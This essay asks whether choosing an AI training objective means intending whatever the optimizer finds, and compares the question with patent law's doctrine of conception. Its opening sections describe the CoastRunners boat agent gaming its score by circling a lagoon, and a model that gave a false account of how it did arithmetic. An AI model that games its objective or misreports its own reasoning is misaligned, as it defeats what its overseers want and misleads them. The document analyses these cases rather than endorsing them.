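# When does setting an objective amount to intending what an optimizer produces? The test from patent inventorship

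## What is the question, and why look to patent law for an answer?

A person who trains an AI system chooses an objective, which is a score for the training process to improve. The process then produces behaviour that the person may never have pictured. Whether choosing the objective amounts to intending that behaviour matters when the behaviour does damage and people ask who is responsible. US patent courts have dealt with a related question since at least the 1920s. When one person sets a problem and somebody or something else supplies the solution, the court has to decide whether the first person *conceived* the invention.

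A small, harmless case from December 2016 shows the difficulty on the AI side. Researchers at OpenAI had been training an agent, a program that learns to act by trial and error, to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei wrote in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the team had "assumed" the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and so had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

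The agent found an isolated lagoon containing three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It kept driving round the lagoon in a large circle, timed to reach the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than human players achieved, and higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally.

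In what sense did its makers intend the circling? They set the agent to get a high score, and circling scores higher than racing, so in that sense the agent did what they asked. Yet they called the behaviour unexpected, and they wanted a boat that finished races. DeepMind (2020), which retells the story as an example of specification gaming (scoring well on the objective in a way that defeats its purpose), describes the points as a "shaping reward", an extra reward that a designer adds to help an agent along. In OpenAI's own account, however, the points came with the game. The researchers took an existing score and relied on it as a proxy for finishing races, which makes the charge that they asked for the circling weaker than it first sounds.

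The boat example is old by the standards of the field, but its makers still consider it relevant. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025), by then working at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that there is no difference between the boat and a language model trained on a confusing reward that roughly tracks being helpful. That seems right about the structure of the problem, since in both cases a measurable score stands in for what people want. But the language model's failure may be harder to notice than that of a burning boat going round in circles.

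### How training differs from writing instructions

A conventional program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote, but nobody wrote an instruction that sent OpenAI's boat round the lagoon. If OpenAI's staff had programmed the boat by hand, a programmer would have written that instruction, and there would be little doubt that the programmer intended the result, barring a bug.

The staff had a model to train. A model of this kind is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the weights as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. Training consists of changing the weights, which are usually random at first and produce useless output.

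To change them for the better, the process needs a definition of better, and the objective supplies it. An objective can take the form of a reward to raise or a loss to lower. The optimizer is the procedure that searches for weights that do well on it. In the commonest one, gradient descent, the computer works out for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

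new weight = old weight − step size × (rate at which the loss changes with that weight)

It repeats this over a large number of examples. A model that learns by reinforcement, as the boat did, gets its examples by acting. It tries something, the game returns points, and the optimizer adjusts the weights so that actions which tended to lead to points become more likely. Nothing in the procedure refers to racing or to a finishing line, so the optimizer reinforces actions that earn points even when they don't help the boat finish the race.

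Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes this as an inversion of the older way of computing. Traditionally, people supplied data and a recipe and got a result. In machine learning, they supply data and the intended goal, and the computer works out the recipe, like a machine that is given a destination and has to find the best route. Hilbert also separates two words that ordinary speech conflates. A goal is what the objective encodes, and an intention is the human act of choosing that goal and standing behind it. Every objective therefore has somebody's intention behind it. This is surely true of the boat, since somebody decided to train on the game's score. But choosing a goal does not yet involve forming any view about how to reach it, and the boat's circling was the means that training found.

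People can choose a model's training objective without knowing how the model will meet it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that Claude models "aren't programmed directly by humans" but learn their own strategies during training, and that these strategies arrive "inscrutable to us". When Anthropic's researchers examined how a model adds 36 and 59, they found that it ran two computations in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other determining the last digit exactly, and then combined the results. No engineer had designed that method, and the researchers had to discover it in the finished model. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

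Clark calls such systems "more akin to something grown than something made". The phrase captures the surprise well but understates how much developers choose. They also select the data, run further rounds of training to correct what they dislike, and test the result between rounds. Developers who do all this may have a fair idea of what training will produce, at least in some respects.

### The two parts of an invention

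US patent law divides the making of an invention into two parts, and the person who sets a goal can fail to supply either.

Conception is the mental part of inventing. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), in the chapter of its examiners' manual headed *Pre-AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(g)*, takes its definition from the 1929 decision *Townsend v. Smith*, which requires the inventor to form in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A person who only wants a certain result, or sees that it would be useful, has not conceived the invention. One rough check is whether someone with ordinary skill in the field could now build the invention without extensive experiments or further inventing. It is harder to say how complete the idea has to be, and what happens when nobody can know in advance whether it will work. Courts have settled these questions case by case.

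Reduction to practice is usually the physical part of inventing. In an actual reduction to practice, the inventor builds the invention or carries out the process, with every claimed element, and shows that it works for its intended purpose. It need not be ready to sell. Someone else can do the building on the inventor's behalf. In a constructive reduction to practice, the inventor instead files a patent application that discloses enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention.

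In a dispute about a dog harness, one person set the goal and built the device, while another suggested how to meet the goal. Jeff VerHoef's dog Reilly had trouble walking after surgery and dragged a hind paw on its knuckles. VerHoef tried an underwater treadmill, a harness from a shop, and a copy of that harness he made at home, but none of them helped. He then realised that the harness would work better if it connected to the dog's toes, and told the vet, Alycia Lamb, that there had to be a way to do it. Lamb suggested a figure-eight strap around the toes and lower leg. VerHoef went home, built it, and adjusted it until it worked.

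The two applied for a patent together and then fell out. In December 2011, they filed separate applications on the same day with the same main claim, each as sole inventor. The patent office rejected VerHoef's, and VerHoef appealed. Writing for the federal appeals court that hears patent cases, Lourie (2018) upheld the rejection in *In re VerHoef*. VerHoef conceded that the figure-eight loop was essential and that Lamb had thought of it, but claimed to have kept "intellectual domination and control of the work" throughout. The court rejected this argument because conception requires a particular solution to the problem, not just a "general goal or research plan". VerHoef had narrowed the problem to a point just above the dog's toes, but the loop that solved it was Lamb's idea.

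The court treated VerHoef and Lamb as joint inventors, so the ruling does not mean that a person who sets a goal and does the building contributes nothing. But VerHoef could not claim sole credit for Lamb's solution just by having asked for it, even though he had built every version by hand.

### Why the law keeps them apart

The practical reason is that a patent has to name the right people. Under the law that governed VerHoef's application, an applicant who "did not himself invent the subject matter" could not have a patent, and the manual's chapter on that rule, *Pre-AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(f)*, requires the application to name the correct inventors. In a workshop or laboratory, it is seldom obvious who they are, because one person may have the idea, a second build it, a third pay for it, and a fourth run the department. *Who Is an Inventor?*, the University of Tennessee Research Foundation's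 guide for the university's researchers, says that neither the title of department head nor a contribution of a million dollars makes anyone an inventor. It also explains that the builder, who often does the longest part of the work, is not an inventor either if the idea was complete, because the definition of a complete idea is that turning it into a device takes only ordinary skill. If the builder had to invent something to make it work, the idea was not complete and the builder is an inventor too.

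So the line between the parts can move during the work, and courts have found it hard to draw. Lourie quotes a 1972 opinion's description of joint inventorship as "one of the muddiest concepts in the muddy metaphysics of patent law". Fellmeth argues in a law-journal article that the criteria have to be specific enough for research teams to apply them with some confidence, and puts the share of patents that list more than one inventor at about half.

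There is so much case law on conception because the United States used to give priority to whoever invented first. For applications filed since March 16, 2013, it looks instead to who filed first. Under the old rule, when two people claimed the same invention, officials had to date both the idea and the working device. Someone who conceived first but built second could still win by having worked diligently from just before the rival had the idea. Tribunals therefore had to decide on what day an idea was complete, and they required evidence beyond the inventor's word. Few other bodies of law have had to be so exact about when a person goes from wanting a result to having a solution. Conception still decides who counts as an inventor.

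### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Several parties *caused* the boat to circle. The game's designers put three targets in a lagoon, and OpenAI's staff chose the score as the objective and started the run. Causation of this sort is easy to establish, but it doesn't show what anyone had in mind.

Somebody *conceived* the circling only if they had it in mind beforehand, and on OpenAI's account nobody did. A player could easily have noticed the lagoon years earlier and worked out the timing, and would then have conceived the trick without causing the agent to do anything.

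Who *intended* the circling depends on what a person was trying to bring about. An engineer who pictures the circling exactly and writes a rule to prevent it has conceived it without intending it. The boat example leaves open whether a person can also intend a result without having pictured it, and theories of intention differ on this.

Who must answer for an output is another question, since people regularly answer for things they neither pictured nor wanted, as parents and employers do. Hilbert holds that liability for an AI system's output does not depend on anyone's having intended that specific output. It divides the legal inquiry into attribution (was this the party's own intentional conduct, and under what description?), causation, and apportionment. Conception is not a separate step in that inquiry, but it matters indirectly, because Hilbert grades responsibility partly by how specific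 a party's intention was about the particular output.

Even careful record-keepers confuse intent with foresight. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the boat with "AI" as the main cause and "Unintentional" under intent. It sensibly records cause and intent in separate fields, but it defines intent by whether the outcome was expected, which is a matter of foresight. A surgeon expects the patient to be sore afterwards but doesn't operate in order to cause soreness.

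### An argument by analogy

Patent law decides who gets credit for an invention. No patent court has ruled on blame for what a trained model does, and the law of conception doesn't bind a court that has to decide that question. The comparison is useful because patent law has a worked-out distinction between having a goal and having the thing that meets it. Courts have tested that distinction on facts where one person plainly had the goal and someone else had the thing that met it.

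Others have compared the two fields. A patent treatise by Peter Rosenberg, quoted in the University of Tennessee guide, likens conception and reduction to practice to the guilty mind and the guilty act in criminal law, though only "to a limited extent". The likeness is limited because a guilty mind involves fault, while conceiving an invention such as the figure-eight strap does not. More recently, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) treats copyright, patents and tort (the law of civil wrongs) together. It also notes that when a person and an AI system keep adapting to one another, it may be unclear where a conception came from, which makes the patent test harder to carry over. Lamb's contribution was one remark at the end of an appointment, recorded in VerHoef's own affidavit. When developers repeatedly adjust a training objective after looking at the results, there may be no single moment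 like this to identify.

The incentives also differ, because VerHoef wanted credit for conceiving the harness, while a developer whose system has done harm would much rather not have conceived what it did. Courts made the test for conception demanding so that people could not claim inventions they had only wished for. If the same test were used to assign blame without adjustment, it would favour a developer who deliberately avoided thinking about what the objective might produce.

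## What must a person have in mind to have conceived an invention?

Under the definition of conception that US courts took from *Townsend v. Smith*, the idea must be definite, permanent, complete and operative. People who claim an invention often meet only some of these requirements. The fullest account of what the words mean is in *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), a Federal Circuit decision on who invented the use of the drug AZT against AIDS. The same appeals court later ruled against Jeff VerHoef over the dog harness, relying on the phrase "general goal or research plan", which appears in the AZT opinion.

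An idea is definite when the inventor has a particular solution to the problem. A goal, such as curing a disease, is not a solution, and neither is a plan to test compounds until one works. Someone who has only a goal or a plan can't describe the invention in any detail, and the court judges whether a person has conceived an invention by whether they can describe it.

An idea is permanent when its substance has stopped changing. An inventor who keeps revising an idea because experiments keep failing doesn't yet have in mind the version that will eventually work.

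Whether the inventor's idea was complete depends on how the patent's claims describe the invention. These claims come at the end of every patent and set out, feature by feature, what the owner can stop other people from making or doing. The USPTO's manual cites a 1985 decision, *Coleman v. Dines*, for the rule that the inventor must have known of every feature in the claim at the time of the alleged conception. For example, a doctor who gives a patient a drug performs one act, but a claim to "treating the infection" and a claim to "raising the blood count" require the inventor to have had different ideas.

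The last requirement is that turning the idea into a working invention takes only ordinary skill. It can still take a good deal of labour, but not extensive research.

Malcolm Howard, the trial judge in the AZT case, divided these requirements into a subjective element and an objective one in *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (Eastern District of North Carolina, 1993). The subjective element is the inventor's state of mind, and Howard required little more than that the idea be definite. It need not be reasonable, scientifically accurate or capable of proof. The objective element is whether a person of ordinary skill could carry out the idea as the inventor defined it. Courts also want evidence from the time, preferably a document, because nobody can inspect a past thought and an inventor in a lawsuit has an incentive to recall having had the whole idea early.

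### AZT and the mouse viruses

AIDS destroys T-cells, white blood cells that the immune system depends on. In mid-1984 scientists discovered that a retrovirus, HIV, causes AIDS, and the drug company Burroughs Wellcome began to look for a compound that would stop the virus. The company tested compounds on two retroviruses that infect mice, not on live HIV. A team under Samuel Broder at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, did work with live HIV and had a line of human T-cells for testing drugs against it. In the autumn of 1984 Broder agreed to test compounds that Burroughs Wellcome sent under code names.

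On October 29, 1984, Janet Rideout of Burroughs Wellcome picked AZT and several other compounds for the mouse tests. Her colleague Martha St. Clair ran the tests and found that AZT was strongly active against both viruses at low concentrations. On December 5, Rideout, St. Clair and three other company scientists met to discuss patenting AZT as a treatment for AIDS. On February 4, 1985, the company sent Broder a sample labelled Compound S. By February 6 it had a draft patent application that gave the structure of AZT and explained how to prepare it as a medicine, how much to give and by what route. Broder's colleague Mitsuya then tested the sample, and on February 20 Broder telephoned to report that it worked against HIV.

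The lawsuit was about whether the company's scientists had already conceived the invention when they wrote the draft, two weeks before the telephone call. In March 1991 Barr Laboratories asked regulators for permission to sell a generic version of AZT, and Burroughs Wellcome sued. Barr argued that Broder and Mitsuya were joint inventors, which would have given the government a share of the patents. Barr had taken a licence from the government, so that share would have given it some protection. Another generic manufacturer, Novopharm, argued that the patents were invalid because they left out the NIH scientists. Both companies needed to show that nobody had conceived the invention before the NIH test. They argued that mouse viruses are a poor guide to HIV, so until February 20 the company's scientists only hoped that AZT would work and had not yet conceived an invention.

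Howard ended the trial in its fourth week. He ruled that the reliability of the mouse tests had no legal relevance, and the generic companies' lawyers conceded that they couldn't win without that issue.

On appeal, the Federal Circuit agreed about five of the six patents. The inventors had started with the general goal of treating AIDS. By February 6 they had chosen a particular drug, and their draft described its use in enough detail that Barr and Novopharm admitted a skilled person could follow it. The doses in the draft matched those that regulators approved in 1987. The court held that conception does not depend on whether the inventor believes the invention will work or on why the inventor chose one approach over another, so Rideout's reasons for picking AZT did not matter.

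The judges thought Howard had underrated the NIH scientists by calling them a "pair of hands". Broder and Mitsuya had used their own patented cells, and very few other people could have interpreted the results. But the two scientists had used their skill to test an idea that was already complete, and their results counted as the company's under the rule of inurement.

The court treated what happened after February 6 as evidence that the idea had been definite all along, because brief testing confirmed the draft and no long period of research and modification followed. Judge Lourie, who would write the dog-harness opinion 24 years later, objected to that reasoning in a separate opinion. He argued that a conception is complete or incomplete on the day the inventor has it, and that later success or failure can't change it. An inventor has still conceived an invention even if it turns out not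 to work. The disagreement made no difference to the five patents, because the test succeeded, but the same issue arose thirty years later in a case where the first tests failed.

### The T-cell patent

The sixth patent claims a method of increasing the number of T-cells in a person with HIV by giving the person AZT. The doctor's steps are the same as in the other method patents, and only the stated result differs.

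Broder and another NIH scientist, Robert Yarchoan, first observed the rise in T-cells in a patient study they ran as part of the clinical trials. Broder reported it to the company on July 23, 1985. Nothing in the record before that date showed that the company's inventors had thought AZT could raise anyone's T-cell count. Howard had not considered this a problem, because he found that the rise was an "obvious" natural phenomenon that would follow from stopping the virus. Burroughs Wellcome went further and argued that the rise was inevitable, so the NIH scientists had merely noticed a property of a treatment that somebody else had invented.

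The majority on appeal did not think this was enough. Conception, the judges wrote, depends on whether the inventors "actually had in their minds" the required idea, not on whether a skilled person could have thought of it. The judges saw evidence on both sides. The draft application stated that HIV destroys T-cells and that AZT treats HIV, which makes it easy to infer that the cells would recover. Under the company's draft plan for the patient study, doctors were to monitor T-cell counts. But Broder testified that until the patients' results came in, nobody could tell whether lost T-cells ever came back. An earlier drug, suramin, had shown some activity against the virus without any such recovery, so skilled people might have expected AZT only to halt the losses. Broder may also have helped to write the study plan, which would make it poor evidence of what the company's scientists were thinking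 on their own. The court sent the sixth patent back for the trial judge to reconsider.

Lourie dissented. He argued that the rise in T-cells was an inherent result of treating HIV with AZT, and that inventors are entitled to the inherent benefits of what they invent. He compared the majority's approach to calling the use of aspirin for pain one invention and the way aspirin relieves pain another. The comparison is a good one, but the majority's ruling was narrower than it may seem. Neither side had asked the court to decide whether the sixth patent covered the same invention as the others, so the judges had to assume that it covered a different one. They held that when a patent claims an effect, the fact that the effect was inevitable does not prove that the inventors had thought of it. They did not hold that the inventors lacked the idea, or that every inevitable effect of an invention needs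 its own conception.

### Doubt and failed experiments

The AZT inventors were lucky that their drug passed the first serious test. The court had a harder case with CRISPR-Cas9, a system for cutting DNA at a chosen place. The Cas9 protein does the cutting, and RNA guides it to the matching stretch of DNA. The guide normally consists of two RNA molecules. A group that included Jennifer Doudna of the University of California and Emmanuelle Charpentier joined the two into a single guide and got the system to cut DNA outside cells. The patent dispute is about who first invented single-guide CRISPR that works inside eukaryotic cells, the kind that animals and plants have.

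On March 1, 2012, Martin Jinek of the California group drew the parts of the system in a notebook, with the label "target DNA in mammalian cell". Over the following months the group and its collaborators had little success getting the system to work in living cells. After a first round of experiments on worms failed, Jinek wrote to a colleague in July that there were "just too many parameters to optimize at this point". Feng Zhang's team at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts had a version working in eukaryotic cells by October 5, before the California group did. Because the old first-to-invent rules applied, the California group could still win by proving an earlier conception.

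The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the patent office, ruled for the Broad in February 2022, relying heavily on the California scientists' pessimistic messages. On May 12, 2025, the Federal Circuit set aside the ruling on conception. As Sherkow (2025) recounts in *A "Bare Hope of a Result"*, the court faulted the board for requiring scientists to "know their invention would work". The idea had to be more than a "general hope", but doubts matter only if they lead the scientists to change it in substance. The court also told the board to consider whether a person of ordinary skill could have built the system, whether other laboratories had succeeded, and whether the California scientists had had routine methods in mind.

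On March 26, 2026, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board ruled for the Broad again. In its *Decision on Priority* (2026), the board accepted that the inventors did not need certainty, but found against the California group on how much work remained. The group pointed out that four outside laboratories had got CRISPR working in eukaryotic cells within months of hearing about the single guide. The board answered that those laboratories had more than ordinary skill. Some had also altered the design, adding to the guide two loops that the California group had not used in its experiments outside cells. Other experienced researchers had tried and failed in zebrafish and worms. The California group replied that at least one laboratory had succeeded with the original guide, and that the methods for getting it into cells were standard. The board acknowledged that there may have been more than one way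 to succeed, but found that an ordinary research scientist would have needed further instructions or extensive experiments.

The claims require that the CRISPR system be able to cut DNA inside a eukaryotic cell, but they do not list the technical features it needs to do so. The board held that the inventors nevertheless had to have those features in mind, because a system without them would not be the claimed invention. By this reasoning, when a claim describes an invention by what it does, the inventor must have had in mind the features needed to do it, even if the claim does not list them.

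Noonan (2026), in *The Decision on Priority*, argues that the board repeated its earlier mistake in different words. Zhang's team had been reporting failures too, until another scientist told Zhang about the single guide on June 26, 2012. Every laboratory that succeeded used that guide, and none had thought of it before the California group disclosed it. Noonan also asks why the Broad team finished only a few months ahead if it was so much more skilled than ordinary scientists. These are fair objections to how the board weighed the evidence, but they are less effective against its starting point, because the Federal Circuit had held in 2018 that CRISPR in eukaryotic cells was a separate invention from CRISPR in general. A group can supply the essential part of an invention without having conceived all of it. Noonan expected the California group to appeal.

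### Are the rules consistent?

An inventor must do more than hope for a result but need not be certain of it, and the standard between the two is hard to define. The usual authority on the lower limit is *Hitzeman v. Rutter* (Fed. Cir. 2001). According to USPTO's summary, Hitzeman hoped that genetically altered yeast would produce antigen particles with the size and settling rate specified in the claims. The court found no conception because Hitzeman had no definite understanding of whether or how the yeast would make such particles, and no reasonable expectation that it would.

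Two rulings by the same court seem to contradict each other. In the AZT case, the generic drug companies asked the court to require a reasonable expectation of success for conception, and the court answered that "this is not the law". Seven years later, it counted the absence of a reasonable expectation against Hitzeman.

The contradiction shrinks once it is clear what each inventor was hoping for. Burroughs Wellcome's scientists knew exactly what AZT was, how to make it and how much to give, and they hoped it would work. Hitzeman hoped to obtain particles that were themselves the invention, and their size was one of the claimed features. The result depended on processes inside the yeast that Hitzeman could not foresee. On this reading, an inventor may hope that a complete idea will work, but hoping for a missing part of the idea does not complete it.

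That reading explains most of the cases, but it doesn't settle how to treat an effect that is written into a claim. One of the AZT claims covers giving a patient an "effective" amount of the drug. Effectiveness against AIDS is part of that claim, just as particle size was part of Hitzeman's, and on February 6, 1985, nobody at Burroughs Wellcome had more than a hope of it. The court treated the drug's effect as a question of whether the invention worked, but it treated the yeast's output in Hitzeman's case as part of the invention itself. It is hard to find a principle that would let a judge decide in advance which to do. In its 2025 ruling the court tried to separate claims to a biological "result" from claims to a "function". Sherkow, who calls the distinction "complete nonsense", asks whether cutting the genome is a result or a function of Cas9 and its guide, and it seems to be both.

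Sherkow's other complaints about the 2025 ruling vary in strength. One is that it conflicts with the court's own 2018 decision, which found that the California scientists had no reasonable expectation of success in eukaryotic cells. That finding seems hard to reconcile with their having had a definite idea of how to succeed by routine methods. But under the AZT case, a person can have a definite idea without good grounds for expecting it to work, so the two rulings are compatible, though only barely.

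A more fundamental complaint is Sherkow's argument that conception is supposed to happen in the mind, and that the later success of other laboratories reveals nothing about what was in Jinek's mind when he drew the diagram. This is right about the subjective element of the test. But the objective element has always been about what somebody else could do with the idea, so other laboratories' results are relevant to it.

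The remaining objection is that the test depends on hindsight. Suppose two scientists draw the same diagram with the same doubts. One diagram turns out to need only routine work, and the other a further discovery that nobody could have predicted. Under the test as courts now apply it, the first scientist conceived the invention and the second did not, though their thoughts were identical. In his separate opinion of 1994, Lourie tried to keep later events out of the test, but the court has not followed him. So conception is less purely mental than its definition suggests. It requires a definite idea, and it also requires that little searching was in fact left to do.

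### Knowing what a thing does without knowing what it is

The drug's structure was already known in the AZT case, but in two genetic cases of the early 1990s nobody knew the structure of the gene. *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991) concerned the gene for erythropoietin, a protein that stimulates red blood cell production and is used to treat anaemia. The court held that knowing the gene coded for erythropoietin did not amount to conceiving the gene. A gene is a complicated chemical compound, and to conceive a compound an inventor needs an idea of its structure and a workable way to make it. Knowing a biological property is not enough. Until someone has isolated the gene and worked out what it consists of, "the gene for erythropoietin" refers to whatever turns out to fit that description.

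*Fiers v. Revel* (1993) was about the DNA for beta-interferon, a protein that helps the body resist viruses. As the USPTO explains the decision, an inventor who knows what the DNA does and has a method for isolating it, even one that an ordinary scientist could carry out, has not conceived the DNA itself unless they can also define it by its structure or in some equivalent way. The inventor may still have conceived the method and can claim it as a process.

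This result makes more sense if the ordinary-skill requirement is one of several rather than the whole test. A reliable recipe meets that requirement because only routine work remains. But the recipe's owner lacks a definite idea of the product. Until the routine work supplies one, the owner can describe the product only as whatever the recipe will yield.

According to the USPTO, the court held in *Oka v. Youssefyeh* (1988) that conceiving a class of compounds and one example of it may not amount to conceiving another example in that class. The inventor must have had the second example itself in mind.

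### When the idea comes only with success

An inventor who can't describe a thing until it exists conceives it and makes it at the same moment. Patent lawyers call this simultaneous conception and reduction to practice. Asher (2003), in *The Doctrine of Simultaneous Conception and Reduction to Practice*, traces the doctrine to an 1890 treatise by Professor Robinson, who thought it covered nearly all inventions that come from experiment. In these cases, the inventor guesses that a substance will serve some purpose, tries it, and finds that it does. Robinson wrote that there is no conception until the trial succeeds. By that standard, the AZT inventors would not have conceived their invention until Broder telephoned.

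Courts took up the idea half a century later. In *Smith v. Bousquet* (1940), two parties each claimed to have been first to use certain known compounds as insecticides. The court noted that nobody could tell from a compound's structure whether it would kill insects, or which ones, and refused to recognise a conception before reduction to practice. In *Alpert v. Slatin* (1962), one side relied on a programme for exploring whether some electrical process could deposit titanium metal. The programme rested on theory, and serious difficulties came up at every later step. The court treated the programme as a mere hope. It applied the rule again in 1964 to the element americium, whose properties no one could have predicted before making a detectable amount of it.

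According to the USPTO's manual, the patent office's board held in *Dunn v. Ragin* (1941) that a breeder conceives a new variety of plant when it has grown and someone recognises it as new. Before then, the breeder may have chosen the parents and wanted a particular kind of offspring, but no one has the variety itself in mind.

In the AZT case, the Federal Circuit narrowed the rule, holding that an unpredictable field does not by itself prevent conception. Barr and Novopharm had argued from the older cases that nobody can conceive an invention in such a field without some evidence that it works. The court explained that the parties in *Smith v. Bousquet* had failed because they did not know which insects the compounds would kill or how to apply them, so their ideas were incomplete by the normal test. Uncertainty prevents conception when it concerns the idea itself, as it does when one experiment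 after another forces the inventor to change the idea.

Asher thinks the court should have gone further and abandoned the rule. She correctly points out that nothing in the patent statute requires simultaneous conception, but the statute doesn't define conception either, so judges have had to define it themselves. She also sees the rule as an attempt to protect the public from inventions that don't work, which she says is the job of other agencies. That may have been a motive, but the cases give a better reason for the rule, which is that a person searching by trial and error doesn't yet know what the search will find.

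Her argument from fairness is harder to answer. An inventor who must succeed before having any claim to the idea needs a laboratory, staff and money, which small inventors don't have. Even Burroughs Wellcome, a large company, depended on someone else's laboratory to test its drug on live HIV. Asher adds that the rule burdens biotechnology more than other fields, although patent law is meant to treat all technologies alike, and that it could discourage the research it governs, though she offers no measurements of that effect. She replies to the rule's defenders that the ordinary definition of conception already does what the rule is meant to do, as the AZT decision showed.

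Despite her criticism, USPTO still tells examiners that conception and reduction to practice coincide "on rare occasions" in unpredictable technologies, and cites *Hitzeman* as an example. Noonan believes that the board applied this rule to CRISPR in 2026 without admitting it, by treating the difficulty of the experiments as proof that the idea was incomplete. If so, the rule may be used more often than USPTO tells examiners.

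### An objective also describes its product by function

OpenAI gave its boat-racing agent an objective that described the wanted behaviour only by its result, a high score. Like "the DNA that codes for beta-interferon", the objective covers whatever meets the description without specifying what that is. The optimizer corresponds to the method of isolating the DNA, since competent people can run it without knowing what it will produce. By analogy with *Fiers*, the researchers had conceived a process for training an agent on the game's score, but that did not amount to conceiving the circling it produced.

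The court in *Fiers* did not insist on chemical structure in every case and would have accepted an equivalent definition. For a model's behaviour, the natural equivalent is a description of what the system does that doesn't mention the score, such as "circle the lagoon and hit the three targets as they reappear". Somebody who had thought of that before the training run would have had a particular solution in mind, not just the goal of getting as many points as possible. The trained model's weights are the most obvious counterpart of chemical structure, but requiring a developer to have pictured them would make the comparison useless, because nobody pictures weights in advance and so no developer would ever have conceived anything a model does.

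The other rules of conception can count against developers as well as for them. A developer who pictures a specific behaviour and trains for it has conceived it despite any doubts about whether the training would work, just as the AZT inventors had conceived their invention despite similar doubts. If the developer's idea has gaps that the optimizer fills by trial and error, the developer is closer to the people looking for a way to deposit titanium. Even a developer who had the whole behaviour in mind may not have thought of everything it would lead to, just as Burroughs Wellcome's scientists may have had a complete plan for treating HIV without it occurring to them that the patients' T-cells would come back.

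## When do results achieved by others, or by accident, belong to the goal-setter?

US courts do not require inventors to do all the work themselves. In *Shatterproof Glass Corp. v. Libbey-Owens Ford Co* (1985), the Federal Circuit repeated an older ruling that an inventor may use "the services, ideas, and aid of others". The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) quotes that line and the Supreme Court's 1853 opinion on Samuel Morse, the inventor of the telegraph. The Court wrote that seeking advice from the best sources and acting on it, as Morse had, "neither impairs his rights as an inventor, nor detracts from his merits".

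"Ideas" is an odd item on the list, because Jeff VerHoef, the dog owner in the harness case, lost his claim to be the sole inventor by using his vet's idea. Evidently an inventor may use some of other people's ideas but not all of them, and courts have had to work out which.

### Helping with someone else's plan

The easy case is a helper who contributes only general knowledge. In *Hess v. Advanced Cardiovascular Systems* (1997), two doctors were trying to build a balloon catheter for opening narrowed arteries. Their PVC balloons didn't work, and their Teflon ones worked badly. A colleague at Stanford sent them to Hess, an engineer at Raychem, which made heat-shrinkable materials. Hess had no experience of treating arteries, but he helped them develop the catheter. According to the Federal Circuit, apparently nobody raised the question of whether Hess was a co-inventor until a company accused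 of infringing the patent argued that the doctors should have named him. The argument failed under a rule summarized by LexPlug, a publisher of case summaries, that a person who only explains the state of the art, or supplies a product for the invention, has not contributed to its conception.

The leading case on employees is much older. John Goulding, a machinist in Dedham, Massachusetts, spent years trying to simplify the machinery that turned wool into yarn. In the old process, children joined short rolls of wool by rubbing them together by hand. Goulding wanted to eliminate that stage and produce one endless roll. In 1824, when he had nearly finished, he asked Edward Winslow, a blacksmith who worked for him, about devices Winslow had seen at a neighbour's factory. Winslow thought the principle was good but the devices were bad, and suggested using a spool and drum.

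Goulding told Winslow he didn't know anything. When a trial at the mill seemed to work, Goulding said, "Winslow, you have got it", and offered him $2,500 and half of what they could make. The device broke down during a demonstration, and Goulding said he wouldn't give a fig for it. He later changed his mind, added a part of his own that wound the wool evenly onto the spool, and included the result in the machine he patented in 1826.

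Some forty years later, a woollen company accused of infringing the patent claimed that Winslow was the real inventor. Forty people swore that the company's chief witness had a bad reputation for truthfulness, but the company lost even on a version of the facts that favoured it. In the Supreme Court case *Agawam Company v. Jordan* (December 1868 term), Justice Clifford wrote that an employer who already has the plan generally owns any "valuable discoveries ancillary to the plan" that employees make while helping carry it out. Winslow's suggestion would have defeated the patent only if it had contained the plan of the whole improvement, in enough detail for an ordinary mechanic to build it without ingenuity. This is close to applying the ordinary-skill test for conception to the helper. An employee's contribution counts only as help unless the employee conceived a complete invention, in which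 case the employee owns it.

The ruling is narrower than it looks. The company argued that Winslow invented everything, not that he and Goulding invented it together, so the Court never had to decide what credit he deserved for one part. Under the USPTO's test for joint inventors, taken from the 1998 case *Pannu v. Iolab*, each person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or reducing it to practice. The contribution must also be not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention, and must go beyond explaining what people in the field already know. Winslow could argue today that he was a joint inventor, because one claim in Goulding's patent covers bobbins that rest on revolving drums, which sounds like his suggestion. But none of the parts was new, and they didn't work until Goulding added to them.

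Judge Morsell, in Washington, had favoured employers even more strongly in *King v. Gedney* (1856). James King manufactured washing machines, and George Gedney was his foreman. A worker testified that when he asked King for directions about a new valve, King replied, "I do not know anything about it; go to Mr. Gedney." Morsell thought that even this would not make Gedney the inventor "if the general idea was King's", because Gedney would only have been acting as King's servant. King may have had more than a general idea, since two witnesses said he had described the improvement to them in the autumn of 1853. But taken literally, Morsell's rule would credit a goal-setter with nearly everything a servant produced in pursuing the goal, which is hard to reconcile with later decisions that a general goal is not enough.

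The patent office was generous for a long time too. Wiki Law School's *MPEP 2137*, a copy of older text from the examiners' manual, quotes a 1965 board decision that let an inventor adopt a consultant's suggestion even if it "proves to be the key that unlocks his problem". The inventor only had to keep "intellectual domination" of the work by selecting and rejecting ideas. VerHoef relied on the same phrase and lost, and the USPTO now cites his case for the rule that anyone who shares in conceiving a claimed invention is a joint inventor. So recognising a good suggestion and choosing it over others does not make someone the sole inventor, at least when the suggestion supplies an essential part of the invention.

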